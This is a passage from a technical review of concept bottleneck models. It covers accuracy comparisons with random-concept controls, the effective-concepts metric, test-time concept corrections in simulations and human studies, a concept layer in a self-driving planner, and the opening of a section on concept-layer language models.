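Measuring the costs separately requires true concept labels for individual photographs. CUB labels concepts by class, so a flexible predictor can identify the class from them with 100% accuracy, against about 77% for a classifier on a typical backbone. This makes the estimated cost of missing information about −23 points. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) avoids the problem with a synthetic task about robots, where the researchers know which concept is missing and can trace each failure to its cause. They found, for example, that a concept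 embedding model stored the missing concept but made little use of it.

The accounting starts from the unmodified backbone because a concept predictor on top of a frozen backbone has no other source of information about the image. The bottleneck and the classifier on h then differ only in the concept layer. (Where training also adjusts the backbone, as in the 2020 models, the equivalent baseline is the same network trained on the answers alone.)

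Comparisons with other baselines partly measure the quality of the backbone. Tapli and colleagues compare their best model on CIFAR-100, at 92.50%, with the published label-free model, at 65.13%. But their model uses a much stronger image network, the Perception Encoder, while the label-free model's backbone scored only 70.10% by itself. Even if the label-free bottleneck had lost no accuracy, 22 of the 27 points between the models would have remained. A weak black-box baseline also distorts the comparison, by making the gap smaller. *AnyBottle* (2026) tested its method on six datasets, and the gaps between all methods and the black box were narrower on the one where the black box was weak.

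### Why arbitrary names can lose nothing

Suppose the backbone turns each image into a vector h of 512 numbers, and a linear classifier with weight matrix W computes the class scores Wh. A concept layer inserted between them scores each concept with a weighted sum of the entries of h. The 512 weights for a concept are called its direction. If the directions are the rows of a matrix C, the concept scores are Ch.

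If at least 512 of the directions are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, then C has a pseudo-inverse C⁺ that undoes it exactly, so that C⁺Ch = h. Therefore

Wh = W(C⁺C)h = (WC⁺)(Ch)

A label predictor with weights WC⁺ gives the same class scores from the concept scores as the original classifier gave from h, whatever the concepts are called.

Suppose each image is represented by two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the original classifier scores "raven" against "crow" as 2h₁ − h₂, where a positive result means raven. The concept "magistrate" has the score h₁ + h₂, and the concept "emperors" has the score h₁ − h₂. For an image with h = (3, 1), the original score is 5 and the concept scores are 4 and 2. A label predictor with the weights 0.5 and 1.5 gives 0.5 × 4 + 1.5 × 2 = 5, and it matches the original score on every other image too. Its explanation for predicting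 a raven would be "magistrate" (2 points) and "emperors" (3 points).

The argument holds only if the concept scores are linear and passed on without rounding, and the label predictor can put any weight on any concept. Even then, the label predictor may not learn the required weights in training.

With fewer than 512 directions some information goes missing, but the loss is gradual. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, considered k random directions for a backbone with d outputs. For a single class score with weights w, they proved that the best label predictor on the random concepts has an expected squared error of at most

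λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the largest variance of h in any direction. The reason is geometric. A label predictor can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the space the k directions span, and a random k-dimensional space captures on average a fraction k/d of w's squared length. With 256 directions out of 512, the bound is half of what it would be with none. A class score can also be somewhat off without changing which class comes out on top, so accuracy may fall more slowly than the bound.

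Real activations may need even fewer directions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from the common hypothesis that a network's activations fill only a small part of their space. If the 512 numbers in h vary linearly in only 50 independent ways, 50 random directions are enough to recover h exactly. They also allow the concept layer to apply a one-to-one function such as tanh to its scores, as long as the label predictor can reverse it.

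### Tests with random words

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested random descriptions on CLIP without a bottleneck or any training. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waffle". Adding descriptions written by GPT-3 ("which has a round shape") and averaging over several of them raised mean accuracy across eight datasets from 57.34% to 58.56%. Replacing those descriptions with random words and strings of characters gave an accuracy of 58.57%.

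They attribute the gain to averaging over several phrasings. When they used the best-matching description for each class instead of the average, accuracy fell, whereas useful descriptions should have raised it. The linear argument doesn't apply here, since every phrase still contained the class name and the descriptions only had to add a point or so to the accuracy the name achieved. But the result suggests that a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that the content of GPT-3's descriptions helped.

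*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP's scores as concept values, as LaBo does, and trained a linear label predictor on the 200 bird species. With 512 concepts, the number of dimensions in CLIP's vector, phrases of one to five random English words did as well as GPT-3's descriptions. The random phrases did nearly as well with 256 concepts, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

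Yan and colleagues suggest that CLIP's text vectors for random words are nearly at right angles to each other and so preserve almost all of the image vector. Consistent with this, variety mattered more than meaning in a further test when there were many concepts. Phrases that describe birds but resemble each other, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", gave lower accuracy than random words with a large concept set and higher accuracy with a small one.

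One method searches a list of concepts generated by GPT-3 for a small set that separates the classes. It reached 60.27% accuracy on the bird dataset with 32 concepts and 65.17% with 312. Using CLIP scores on the 312 concepts that people designed for the dataset gave 52.60%.

### Counting effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues concluded that accuracy means little unless researchers also fix how many concepts the label predictor may use. They proposed the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

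NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes)

Here is an invented label predictor for four species.

| Species | wing is black | bill is red | belly is white | throat is shaggy | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | +2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| Raven | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 1 |
| Oystercatcher | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Common tern | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |

It has eight nonzero weights and four classes, so its NEC is 2. With true concept values, it classifies every species correctly. If all sixteen weights were nonzero, the NEC would be 4.

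NEC counts the weights per class, but a prediction depends on the weights of every class. The raven's score depends on one concept, but the model predicts "raven" only if that score beats the other three, which together use all four concepts. A model of 200 species with an NEC of 5 has a thousand nonzero weights. NEC also treats five concepts shared by every class the same as five chosen separately for each class from a list of hundreds. This puts the method of Yan and colleagues at a disadvantage, because its label predictor uses every concept for every class. Srivastava and colleagues had to cut it to five concepts in all, and it then identified only 3.63% of the birds.

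Researchers had often explained a prediction by listing only its top five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested whether such a list explains the prediction by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49% of the label-free model's answers on the bird dataset, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of those from Yan and colleagues' method. It changed 0.12% of the answers from Srivastava and colleagues' own model, as expected, since they trained it to an NEC of 5.

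### Labels from an object detector

That model, VLG-CBM, also changes how images get their concept labels. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class. For each training image, Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a text description, searches for the concepts listed for the image's class and draws a box around each one it finds. A concept counts as present if it has a box with a confidence above 0.15. Concepts that never get a box, such as "loud music", are dropped. The concept layer learns from these yes-or-no labels, and a sparse linear label predictor follows.

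On the bird photographs, the detector found 97% of the concepts that the dataset marks as present, and 72% of its detections were right. The larger problem is that the detector looks only for concepts on the correct class's list. If "black wings" is on the crow's list but not the raven's, every raven is labelled "absent" for that concept, and the concept layer learns a "black wings" output that separates crows from ravens instead of detecting wing colour. De Santis and colleagues report that leakage remains in VLG-CBM for this reason.

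The next table gives accuracy in percent for the unmodified backbone and for three kinds of concept layer. In each pair, the first figure is for an NEC of 5 and the second is the average over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The random layer has untrained weights and no names. (The backbone figures for the CIFAR datasets and ImageNet come from the label-free experiments, whose backbones Srivastava and colleagues reused.)

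| Dataset | Backbone | Random layer | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 67.55 / 77.45 | 84.05 / 85.43 | 88.55 / 88.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 29.52 / 47.21 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 65.73 / 66.48 |
| CUB birds | 76.70 | 68.91 / 73.44 | 53.51 / 69.11 | 75.79 / 75.82 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 41.49 / 61.97 | 60.30 / 67.92 | 73.15 / 73.98 |

With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM's accuracy was within one percentage point of the backbone's on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, three points lower on ImageNet, and more than four points lower on CIFAR-100. Allowing more concepts per class barely improved its accuracy, whereas the label-free models became much less accurate when limited to fewer concepts.

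The bird row is suspect. Five random directions per species scored 68.91%, only seven points below VLG-CBM and fifteen above the label-free model, whose concepts have names. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to distinguish the same 200 species, so its vectors cluster by species and even random directions can separate the clusters. With a CLIP backbone that had not trained on these species, the random layer scored 25.37% at the same NEC and VLG-CBM scored 60.38%. How much an NEC of 5 limits the accuracy of arbitrary concepts therefore depends on the backbone. Bird results are easier to interpret alongside the score of a random layer on the same backbone.

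### A concept layer that can't be undone

Tapli and colleagues dispute the first assumption of the linear argument. They point out that the label-free design multiplies h by two matrices in turn, which is the same as multiplying it by a single matrix. Their linear bottleneck scored over 85% on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with random strings of letters as its concepts, and again with terms from the Wikipedia article on Roman law.

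Their remedy is a two-layer concept predictor that sets negative numbers to zero between the layers, so the label predictor can no longer reverse the concept layer with a matrix. When they replaced GPT-3's concepts with random strings, this version's accuracy fell by about 25 points.

That is a large drop, but the model is still right on roughly 60% of images when its concepts are strings such as "gsankm", compared with 1% for guessing. The targets for those concepts are an image-language model's scores for the strings, and those scores still vary with the image. The remedy makes accuracy depend on the names, but it doesn't ensure that the names describe what the concepts measure.

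It also costs accuracy. On ImageNet100, with a ResNet-50 backbone that scored 91.30% unmodified, Tapli and colleagues got these results:

| Concept predictor | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 87.96 | 90.37 |
| Nonlinear | 82.27 | 85.56 |

Distillation, which trains the label predictor to imitate the backbone's own classifier, recovers a little over half of the accuracy that the nonlinear layer loses. On Places365, the distilled model still fell well short of the backbone, with 35.44% accuracy compared with 47.33%. Tapli and colleagues say the distilled models still need to be checked for leakage.

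The size of the gap also depended on which image-language model scored the concepts. For each backbone, the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among four such models.

| Backbone | Unmodified | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 85.56 | 90.12 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 89.28 | 92.22 |
| Franca | 94.10 | 88.40 | 93.68 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 93.56 | 96.14 |

Accuracy was always lowest with a model called SAIL and highest with SigLIP or CLIP, which at best reduced the loss from the bottleneck to about half a percentage point. But these runs had no fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), and the concept set had 4,751 entries.

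Another test by Tapli and colleagues makes the half-point less impressive. They propose checking a concept set before training by measuring how concentrated its scores are. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them to probabilities and compute the entropy, which is 4.61 if all 100 are equal and lower if a few stand out. With SAIL on ImageNet100, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66 and the Roman law terms 4.50. With CLIP, the two averaged 4.479 and 4.480.

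So the image-language model that best distinguished relevant concepts from Roman law terms gave the least accurate bottlenecks, while CLIP, which barely distinguished them by this measure, gave some of the most accurate. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the measure is shaky because, with CLIP, the Roman law terms scored as more suitable for the birds than the birds' own attributes did (4.422 against 4.456). Still, this result is what one would expect if some of the accuracy has little to do with the concepts' names.

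### Small and large budgets in recent work

The most useful recent comparisons report a random control at the same budget. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), which arranges several small bottlenecks in a hierarchy, gives these figures for CIFAR-10:

| Model | Effective concepts per class | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the backbone | – | 94.59 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, named concepts | 56.8 | 91.15 |
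| Ordinary bottleneck, random concepts | 56.8 | 89.20 |
| Concept flow model, named concepts | 6.9 | 91.59 |
| Concept flow model, random concepts | 6.9 | 76.46 |

Both models with named concepts scored about three percentage points below the backbone. With 57 concepts per class, real names scored only two points higher than random ones, but with seven per class they scored fifteen points higher. On the birds, a bottleneck with 344 random concepts per species scored 52.23%, well below the 71.68% of the linear classifier on the backbone.

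Other recent results are harder to interpret. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) holds the NEC of every bottleneck near 30, where a random layer may be nearly as accurate as a named one, judging by the bird row above. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) reports that accuracy, averaged over the two CIFAR datasets and the birds, is already reasonable at 50 concepts and nearly stops rising at 300. It chooses the concepts that best reconstruct the backbone's vector, which is a sensible way to keep accuracy but selects for the same property that lets arbitrary directions predict accurately.

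*AnyBottle* makes the strongest claim, that its bottlenecks match or exceed the black box on tasks from coarse to fine-grained. On five of its six datasets, it uses 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the same sparse autoencoder's features. If that accuracy claim holds up, bottlenecks have largely overcome the loss of accuracy that critics object to, at least in image classification. A comparison with the same number of random directions from the same backbone is still needed to show how much of the accuracy comes from the named concepts.

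## Correcting concepts at test time, in simulation and with people

A bottleneck model that classifies slightly worse than its backbone can still be more useful if people can correct its mistakes. Most evidence that people can do this comes from simulations, in which a program replaces the model's concept predictions with the dataset's labels. Only a few studies have had people make the corrections, and the gains were smaller and depended on the task.

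### Replacing a value

If a user enters true values c_S for a set S of concepts, the model's answer becomes

ŷ = f(c_S, ĉ_rest)

When the label predictor f takes ratings or probabilities as input, the corrected value, such as 1 for "wing is black", directly replaces the predicted one. When f takes logits, Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of the unit's training outputs if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. If those percentiles are 6 and −4 for "wing is black", a birdwatcher who overrules the model on the oystercatcher in glare changes the logit from −1.4 (a probability of 0.2) to 6.

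How well this substitute works depends on how common the concept is. If only 3% of the training photographs show a red bill, the 95th percentile falls among the photographs without one, so a user who enters "bill is red" gives the model a value typical of other bills. Bird concepts near the cut-off of ten species out of 200, or 5%, are close to having this problem. Koh and colleagues called the method ad hoc and suspected that it weakened the corrections. Corrections worked better in a joint model that passed on probabilities, but that model was less accurate before any corrections.

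One question can also settle several concepts at once. The 112 bird concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour. If the answer is "black", the program sets "wing is black" to present and every other wing colour to absent.

### The first simulations

On the X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in the same order for every knee, which they chose using validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, although it was slightly worse than the sequential and joint models before any correction.

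The reason is the mismatch between training and use. Only the independent label predictor was trained on true ratings, which are what the corrections supply. Suppose a concept predictor never rates the narrowing of a joint above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. A label predictor trained on its outputs learns that 2 means the worst knees, and it has never seen a 3 when a correction supplies one. Without corrections, the independent label predictor is the mismatched one, because it treats a 2 as a moderate case even when the knee is among the worst.

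Corrections can also make predictions worse, as they did for the joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, corrections helped less, although the two versions had been about equally accurate beforehand. They could not explain the difference, but it means that a developer can't predict from task accuracy and concept accuracy alone how a model will respond to corrections.

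The X-ray result is realistic in one respect, because most of the "true" concept values came from a single radiologist and not from a consensus. Koh and colleagues therefore suggested that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that only studies with people could settle the question.

The bird simulation is further from practice. The program went through the groups of concepts in random order, and accuracy rose substantially only after several groups. It replaced a concept only if the dataset records that part of the bird as visible, but it took the replacement value from the species' row of class-level labels. Each row belongs to one species, so every value it supplied was consistent with the right answer. A birdwatcher would instead report what she sees in the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues found that the workers' original labels agree with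 the class-level ones only about 82% of the time, so somebody who judged all 112 concepts by eye would contradict the species' row on about 20 of them. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their results were optimistic for this reason.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

A person's time is limited, so it matters which concepts she checks. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the fixed order with a rule called CooP that picks the next question separately for each input. It gives every concept that nobody has checked yet the score

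scoreᵢ = αHᵢ + βIᵢ − γqᵢ

and asks about the one with the highest score. Hᵢ is the entropy of the predicted probability, which is highest at 0.5. The cost of asking is qᵢ. The influence Iᵢ measures how much the answer could move the current prediction k:

Iᵢ = | E[p(y = k | cᵢ = v)] − p(y = k) |

where the average E runs over the possible answers v, weighted by the model's own probability for each, and the other concepts keep their current values. Chauhan and colleagues rescale the three quantities to lie between 0 and 1, and tune α, β and γ on validation data. After each answer, the rule recomputes the scores, until the budget runs out.

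In the toy bird classifier, the totals for the photograph in glare were 3.0 for the tern, 2.0 for the oystercatcher and −3.2 for the crow. Taking the exponential of each total and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the tern a probability of 0.73. The table omits the belly because its numbers are the same as the bill's.

| Concept | Predicted | Entropy (bits) | Tern's probability if present | Tern's probability if absent | Influence |
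|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing is black | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.024 |
| Bill is red | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.005 |

With equal costs, the rule asks about the wing, and the answer changes the prediction to "oystercatcher". The influence figures look small for a concept that can move the tern's probability from 0.73 to 0.10 because the formula averages the possible new probabilities before comparing them with the current one. An unlikely large drop and a likely small rise therefore almost cancel. Averaging the sizes of the two changes instead would give 0.23 for the wing and 0.04 for the bill. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Shin, Jo and colleagues, compares several such rules, including some based on the uncertainty of a concept and others based on the expected change in the prediction.

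All such rules can overlook a confident mistake. If the glare had pushed the wing's probability down to 0.02 instead of 0.2, its entropy would be 0.14 bits, the lowest of the three, and the rule would select the bill or the belly first. Chauhan and colleagues recalibrate the concept probabilities so that, on average, concepts predicted at 0.2 are present a fifth of the time, but this cannot identify which confident predictions are wrong.

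They tested CooP on the bird photographs, the knee X-rays and CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with 13 concepts. The chest X-rays show why the score should include the cost of labelling each concept. A layperson can see a support device, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some of the other concepts need a radiologist. With five questions, CooP improved on competing methods by 5 to 10%. They again took the answers from the datasets' labels, which amounts to assuming that whoever answers is always right.

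### Letting one correction change other concepts

In the basic design, a correction changes only the concepts that the user enters, which can leave the label predictor with a combination that no bird has. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive model partly avoids this. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues proposed in 2024, describe all the concepts together. For each input they predict a mean μ for the concept logits and also a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the logits vary together. When a user sets the logit of concept i to a value a, the standard formula for a normal distribution moves the mean of every other concept j to

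μⱼ + (Σᵢⱼ / Σᵢᵢ)(a − μᵢ)

Suppose that, because of the glare, the model predicts a logit of −1.4 for "wing is black" and −1.0 for "tail is black", with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. If the birdwatcher sets the wing logit to 3, the tail logit rises by 0.8 × 4.4 = 3.52 to 2.52. The probability that the tail is black rises from 0.27 to 0.93, so her one answer corrects both concepts.

The second correction can be wrong when the correlation doesn't hold. For a bird with black wings and a pale tail, a correct answer about the wings would produce a wrong value for the tail. Class-level labels also exaggerate the benefit on the bird dataset because they give every bird of a species the same concept values. A correction that suggests one species can then supply many of that species' other values.

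### Inputs unlike the training data

People are most likely to want to correct a model when an input is unfamiliar. Many designs also give the label predictor information beyond the named concepts, and this extra information is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In a concept embedding model, for example, it comes from the image. When the image is unlike the training images, the extra information can mislead the label predictor even after someone corrects the concepts. If it reflects glare in a photo of an oystercatcher, the effect of the glare remains after a birdwatcher corrects the wing concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues call this problem "leakage poisoning" in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. Their model, MixCEM, learns to use the extra information only when it resembles what appeared in training.

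*Measuring What Matters* shows another way that corrections fail on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers drew 7,680 fictional robots that differ in nine body parts, and wrote the rule that divides them into "Glorps" and "Drents". The robots' feet are either flat or pointed and come in ten shapes. The training images include six of these shapes and the test images include all ten, so 40% of the test robots have foot shapes that were not in the training images.

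They then trained ordinary bottlenecks on two lists of concepts. The first holds the concepts in the rule, including whether the feet are pointed. The second holds what an annotator would list after looking at the training images, with a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes. After a program corrected every concept, the model with the first list correctly classified 91% of the robots with new feet and 93% of the others. The model with the second list correctly classified only 77% of the robots with new feet and 92% of the others. All six foot concepts are false for a new foot, so even perfect answers give the label predictor no information about whether the foot is pointed.

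Concept embeddings did contain that information, since a probe trained on the robots with new feet read the foot shape from them with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on familiar feet scored between 30% and 90% on the new ones, so a label predictor fitted to the training robots could not rely on the foot-shape information in the embeddings.

### Corrections that make no difference, or do damage

Because the benchmark has a known rule, it can also separate the effects of the concept list, the labels and whoever answers. For comparison, an end-to-end network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The table gives the percent accuracy of ordinary bottlenecks before any corrections and after replacing the values of up to all the uncertain concepts. The new values came from the true labels, from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, or from a language model that looked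 at the image. The last three lists use Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free bottleneck.

| Concept list | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the rule | 84.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| An annotator's list | 77.6 | 85.7 | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 | 55.4 | 41.1 |
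| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 49.9 |

Only the model with the rule's own concepts overtook the end-to-end network. It reached 91.8% after only one corrected concept per robot. With the annotator's list, the bottleneck stayed about two points behind even after every correction.

With the machine-made lists, replacing predicted concepts with the true answers lowered accuracy by 6 to 18 points, the opposite of what a user would expect. With the CLIP labels, the corrected model did little better than a coin toss. To find out why, the researchers rounded each model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1. This changed no concept from present to absent or back, yet accuracy dropped by a similar amount. The label predictors had evidently learned to rely on the exact size of the soft values, which any correction erased. The researchers found the same drop on two real datasets.

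Energy-based concept bottleneck models failed differently. They learn to detect the concepts and predict the label together, from one encoding of the image. In the benchmark, they predict the label from that encoding until somebody corrects a concept, so their accuracy before corrections is no evidence about the concepts. With CLIP's labels, an energy-based model classified 83.8% of the robots correctly without intervention, and 66.2% after the program had corrected at most one concept per robot. The concept list can also hurt the encoding. With the annotator's list, the model was 8 points more accurate when the researchers retrained it without the concept terms in its loss. Results such as the design's lead on TravelingBirds are hard to credit to the concepts, because they were also measured without corrections.

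Even with good concepts, corrections help only if the person answering is more reliable than the model. With the rule's concepts, the bottleneck's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when the simulated expert could replace one concept per robot. It was 86.6% when the expert could replace three, and 86.0%, below the end-to-end network, when it could replace all of them. The expert was usually asked first about a concept that the model predicted poorly. For later concepts, the expert's 80% accuracy was presumably often lower than the concept predictor's.

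Two sources of corrections with the same average accuracy can also differ in how much they help, depending on which concepts they get wrong. On the first two lists, the language model and the expert each answered about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the expert's answers produced 42% of the gain that perfect answers would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot has knees. The concept predictor could not detect knees either, so this concept needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees and left the rest unchanged, the gains swapped too.

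The knees also show how a sensible-looking constraint can remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. Both types of robot have knees and the model can't detect them, so a developer might forbid the label predictor from giving knees a negative weight, although the true labeling rule does. This constraint made the bottleneck more accurate without corrections, because the model no longer relied on a concept it could only guess at. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model. Choosing between them on initial accuracy alone would therefore have favored the model that was less accurate after corrections.

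A second task in the benchmark measures how much human checking a model could save. The model has to say whether a completed, partly handwritten Sudoku grid is valid. The task's 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains all nine digits. The model may pass a grid to a person when it is unsure, but it must be right on 99% of the grids it keeps. At that standard, an end-to-end network could handle only 2.6% of the grids and an ordinary bottleneck 79.8%. Corrections added little. When a person checked up to three concepts on each grid the bottleneck had passed on, the share it could handle rose to 84.0%, or 81.9% after subtracting the share of concepts the person checked. When the person checked all 27, it rose to 88.5%, but only 74.5% remained after the same subtraction.

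Small errors add up quickly in this task because one wrong concept can make a valid grid look invalid. If each of the 27 concepts is independently wrong 1% of the time, about 24% of grids contain an error, and at 3%, 56% do. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, concept accuracy fell by only a few points, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept grew from a quarter to more than half. The bottleneck then handled only 58.8% of the grids on its own, without corrections.

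### What happens when people do the correcting

Simulated users look at every concept the program shows them and never get tired, but people can only take in a limited number. In experiments with people, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) put the practical limit for concept-based explanations at 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that many models use.

Until recently, studies of whether concepts help people make better decisions were small. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) review two in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. Das and colleagues (2023) found that concept-based explanations improved how people played two games, but they had 15 participants per condition, measured how well people played afterwards without help, and did not let them change the concepts. Furby and colleagues (2025) let people change the concepts of a bottleneck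 model that advised them on blackjack, which seemed to help most when the model was inaccurate. But they had 13 participants per condition, and people had to use a slider to set yes-or-no facts, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten. Neither this study nor a second one with dermatology experts included a group working without the model.

Bogani and colleagues ran two larger experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Bogani and colleagues deliberately chose different kinds of task. Most people have experience of suspicious emails but may disagree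 about whether one applies time pressure. Few people know the sparrows, but almost anyone can see a striped chest.

Each participant judged ten items. The model was right on eight of them, so always following it would give a score of 80%. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: no support, the model's answer, the answer with its six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that the participant could switch on and off to see how the answer changed. Participants were not told whether their judgments were right. The table shows the percentage they got right.

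| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 |

People who saw the concepts along with the model's answer scored 7 points higher than people working alone on the emails, and 9 to 10 points higher on the sparrows. These gains were statistically significant, but most of the improvement came from the model's answer. Adding concepts to the answer brought only 2 to 4 more points, which was not significant in either task. On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts did better than people who saw only the answer (68% against 55%), a difference that was just significant (p = 0.047). The concepts seem to have helped some of them notice the mistake.

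Participants who could edit the concepts did so sensibly but sparingly. They changed 22% of the wrongly detected email concepts and 9% of the correct ones. For the sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. A simulated user corrects every error it is allowed to, but these participants left at least two thirds of the errors in place, even though they saw only six concepts. About 35% of participants never changed a concept.

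People were more accurate on the items where they edited a concept in the sparrow task (88% against 79%), but not in the email task. When Bogani and colleagues left out the sparrow participants who never edited anything, average accuracy with editable concepts rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). They present this as evidence that interactive models can beat an opaque one, provided that people use the interaction. The evidence is weak because the exclusion means the comparison is no longer between random groups. People who edit concepts may be more careful in general, and the group that saw only the answer still included its less careful people. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no improvement on the emails, so carefulness alone is unlikely to explain the sparrow result. That is a fair point, but care may matter more when the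 task is unfamiliar.

The conditions of the sparrow test were also favourable. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, because the class-level labels would have recorded a striped chest even for birds photographed from behind. They also excluded 38% of the sparrow study's recruits for failing an attention check or repeatedly leaving the browser tab, compared with 9% in the email study.

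Editing concepts may lower people's opinion of the model. In both experiments, participants who edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could do the task better than a novice than those who saw only the answer. Ratings of overall trust did not differ significantly. A lower opinion might be appropriate when the model is wrong on a fifth of the items, but Bogani and colleagues warn that a model with poor concepts may lose people's trust even where its answers are good.

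### A concept layer in a robotaxi

People can also use concepts to anticipate a model's mistakes without correcting the concepts. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), developed at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional. CW-Net adds a concept layer to the planner, the network that uses camera and lidar data to decide where the car should drive. The layer translates the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un sistema para descifrar el razonamiento* (2026), the last stage of the planner can choose an action only through these concepts, which would make CW-Net a bottleneck inside a network that is already trained.

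Kenny and colleagues tested it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel to take over when necessary. In one test, the car kept stopping as it approached a cyclist. The driver wrongly assumed that the planner had recognised the cyclist and braked. The concepts showed that the planner's chosen path would have led to a collision and that only the separate emergency brake had stopped the car. Infobae reports that a driver who knows this can slow down earlier or take over in similar situations. This is a strong example of a concept correcting a person's belief about a model, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

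The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. In the MIT article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Zewe (2026) reports that a larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results, and that the concepts do not change how the car drives. VietNamNet reports that participants who saw the explanations predicted the car's next move much better than those who did not. According to Infobae, the simulated scenes came from recordings of Las Vegas streets, and the training data covered 130 million driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts.

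Participants in the driving study had to guess what the machine would do, which is what its concepts describe most directly, whereas those in Bogani and colleagues' experiments had to find the right answer.

Because the planner acts on the concept values, they can accurately describe what led to a manoeuvre even when they are wrong about the road. A driver who sees no "close to cyclist" warning next to a cyclist learns that the planner is not acting on that concept. But she can misread the display in other cases, because a wrong concept may come from the planner misunderstanding the scene or from the added layer translating the planner's understanding poorly, and these need different fixes. The claim that driving performance is unchanged should also face the tests that researchers now apply to image classifiers, including a comparison with arbitrary concepts to show how much the result depends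 on the concepts' names. It would be unusual for a handful of named concepts to carry everything the planner needs.

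## Language models with a concept layer

A language model has to continue any text on any subject, whereas a driving planner chooses among manoeuvres and a bird classifier among species. At each position, the language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in 2026, has a concept layer and a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens.

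A short list of concepts does little to determine the next token. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is", the concept "national capitals" makes Canberra more likely, but Vienna and Lima equally so. Adding "Australia" would single out Canberra, but the next sentence would need other concepts, and tokens such as "of" and the comma belong to no subject. A layer that only added up subjects would also ignore word order, giving "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same values. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, argues that a concept layer may expose meaningful units without guaranteeing that they combine by reusable rules.

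A complete concept set for general text would have to cover facts, grammar and word order, and nobody has such a list. Generative models with a concept layer have therefore kept unnamed units beside the named ones, much like the side channels in image models.

### Keeping concepts out of the unnamed units

Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and others introduced concept bottleneck generative models in 2024. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models map their input to two sets of values, one for supervised concepts and one for whatever else the output needs. A training penalty called the orthogonality loss pushes the vectors for the second set towards right angles with those for the named concepts, so that the two sets hold different information.

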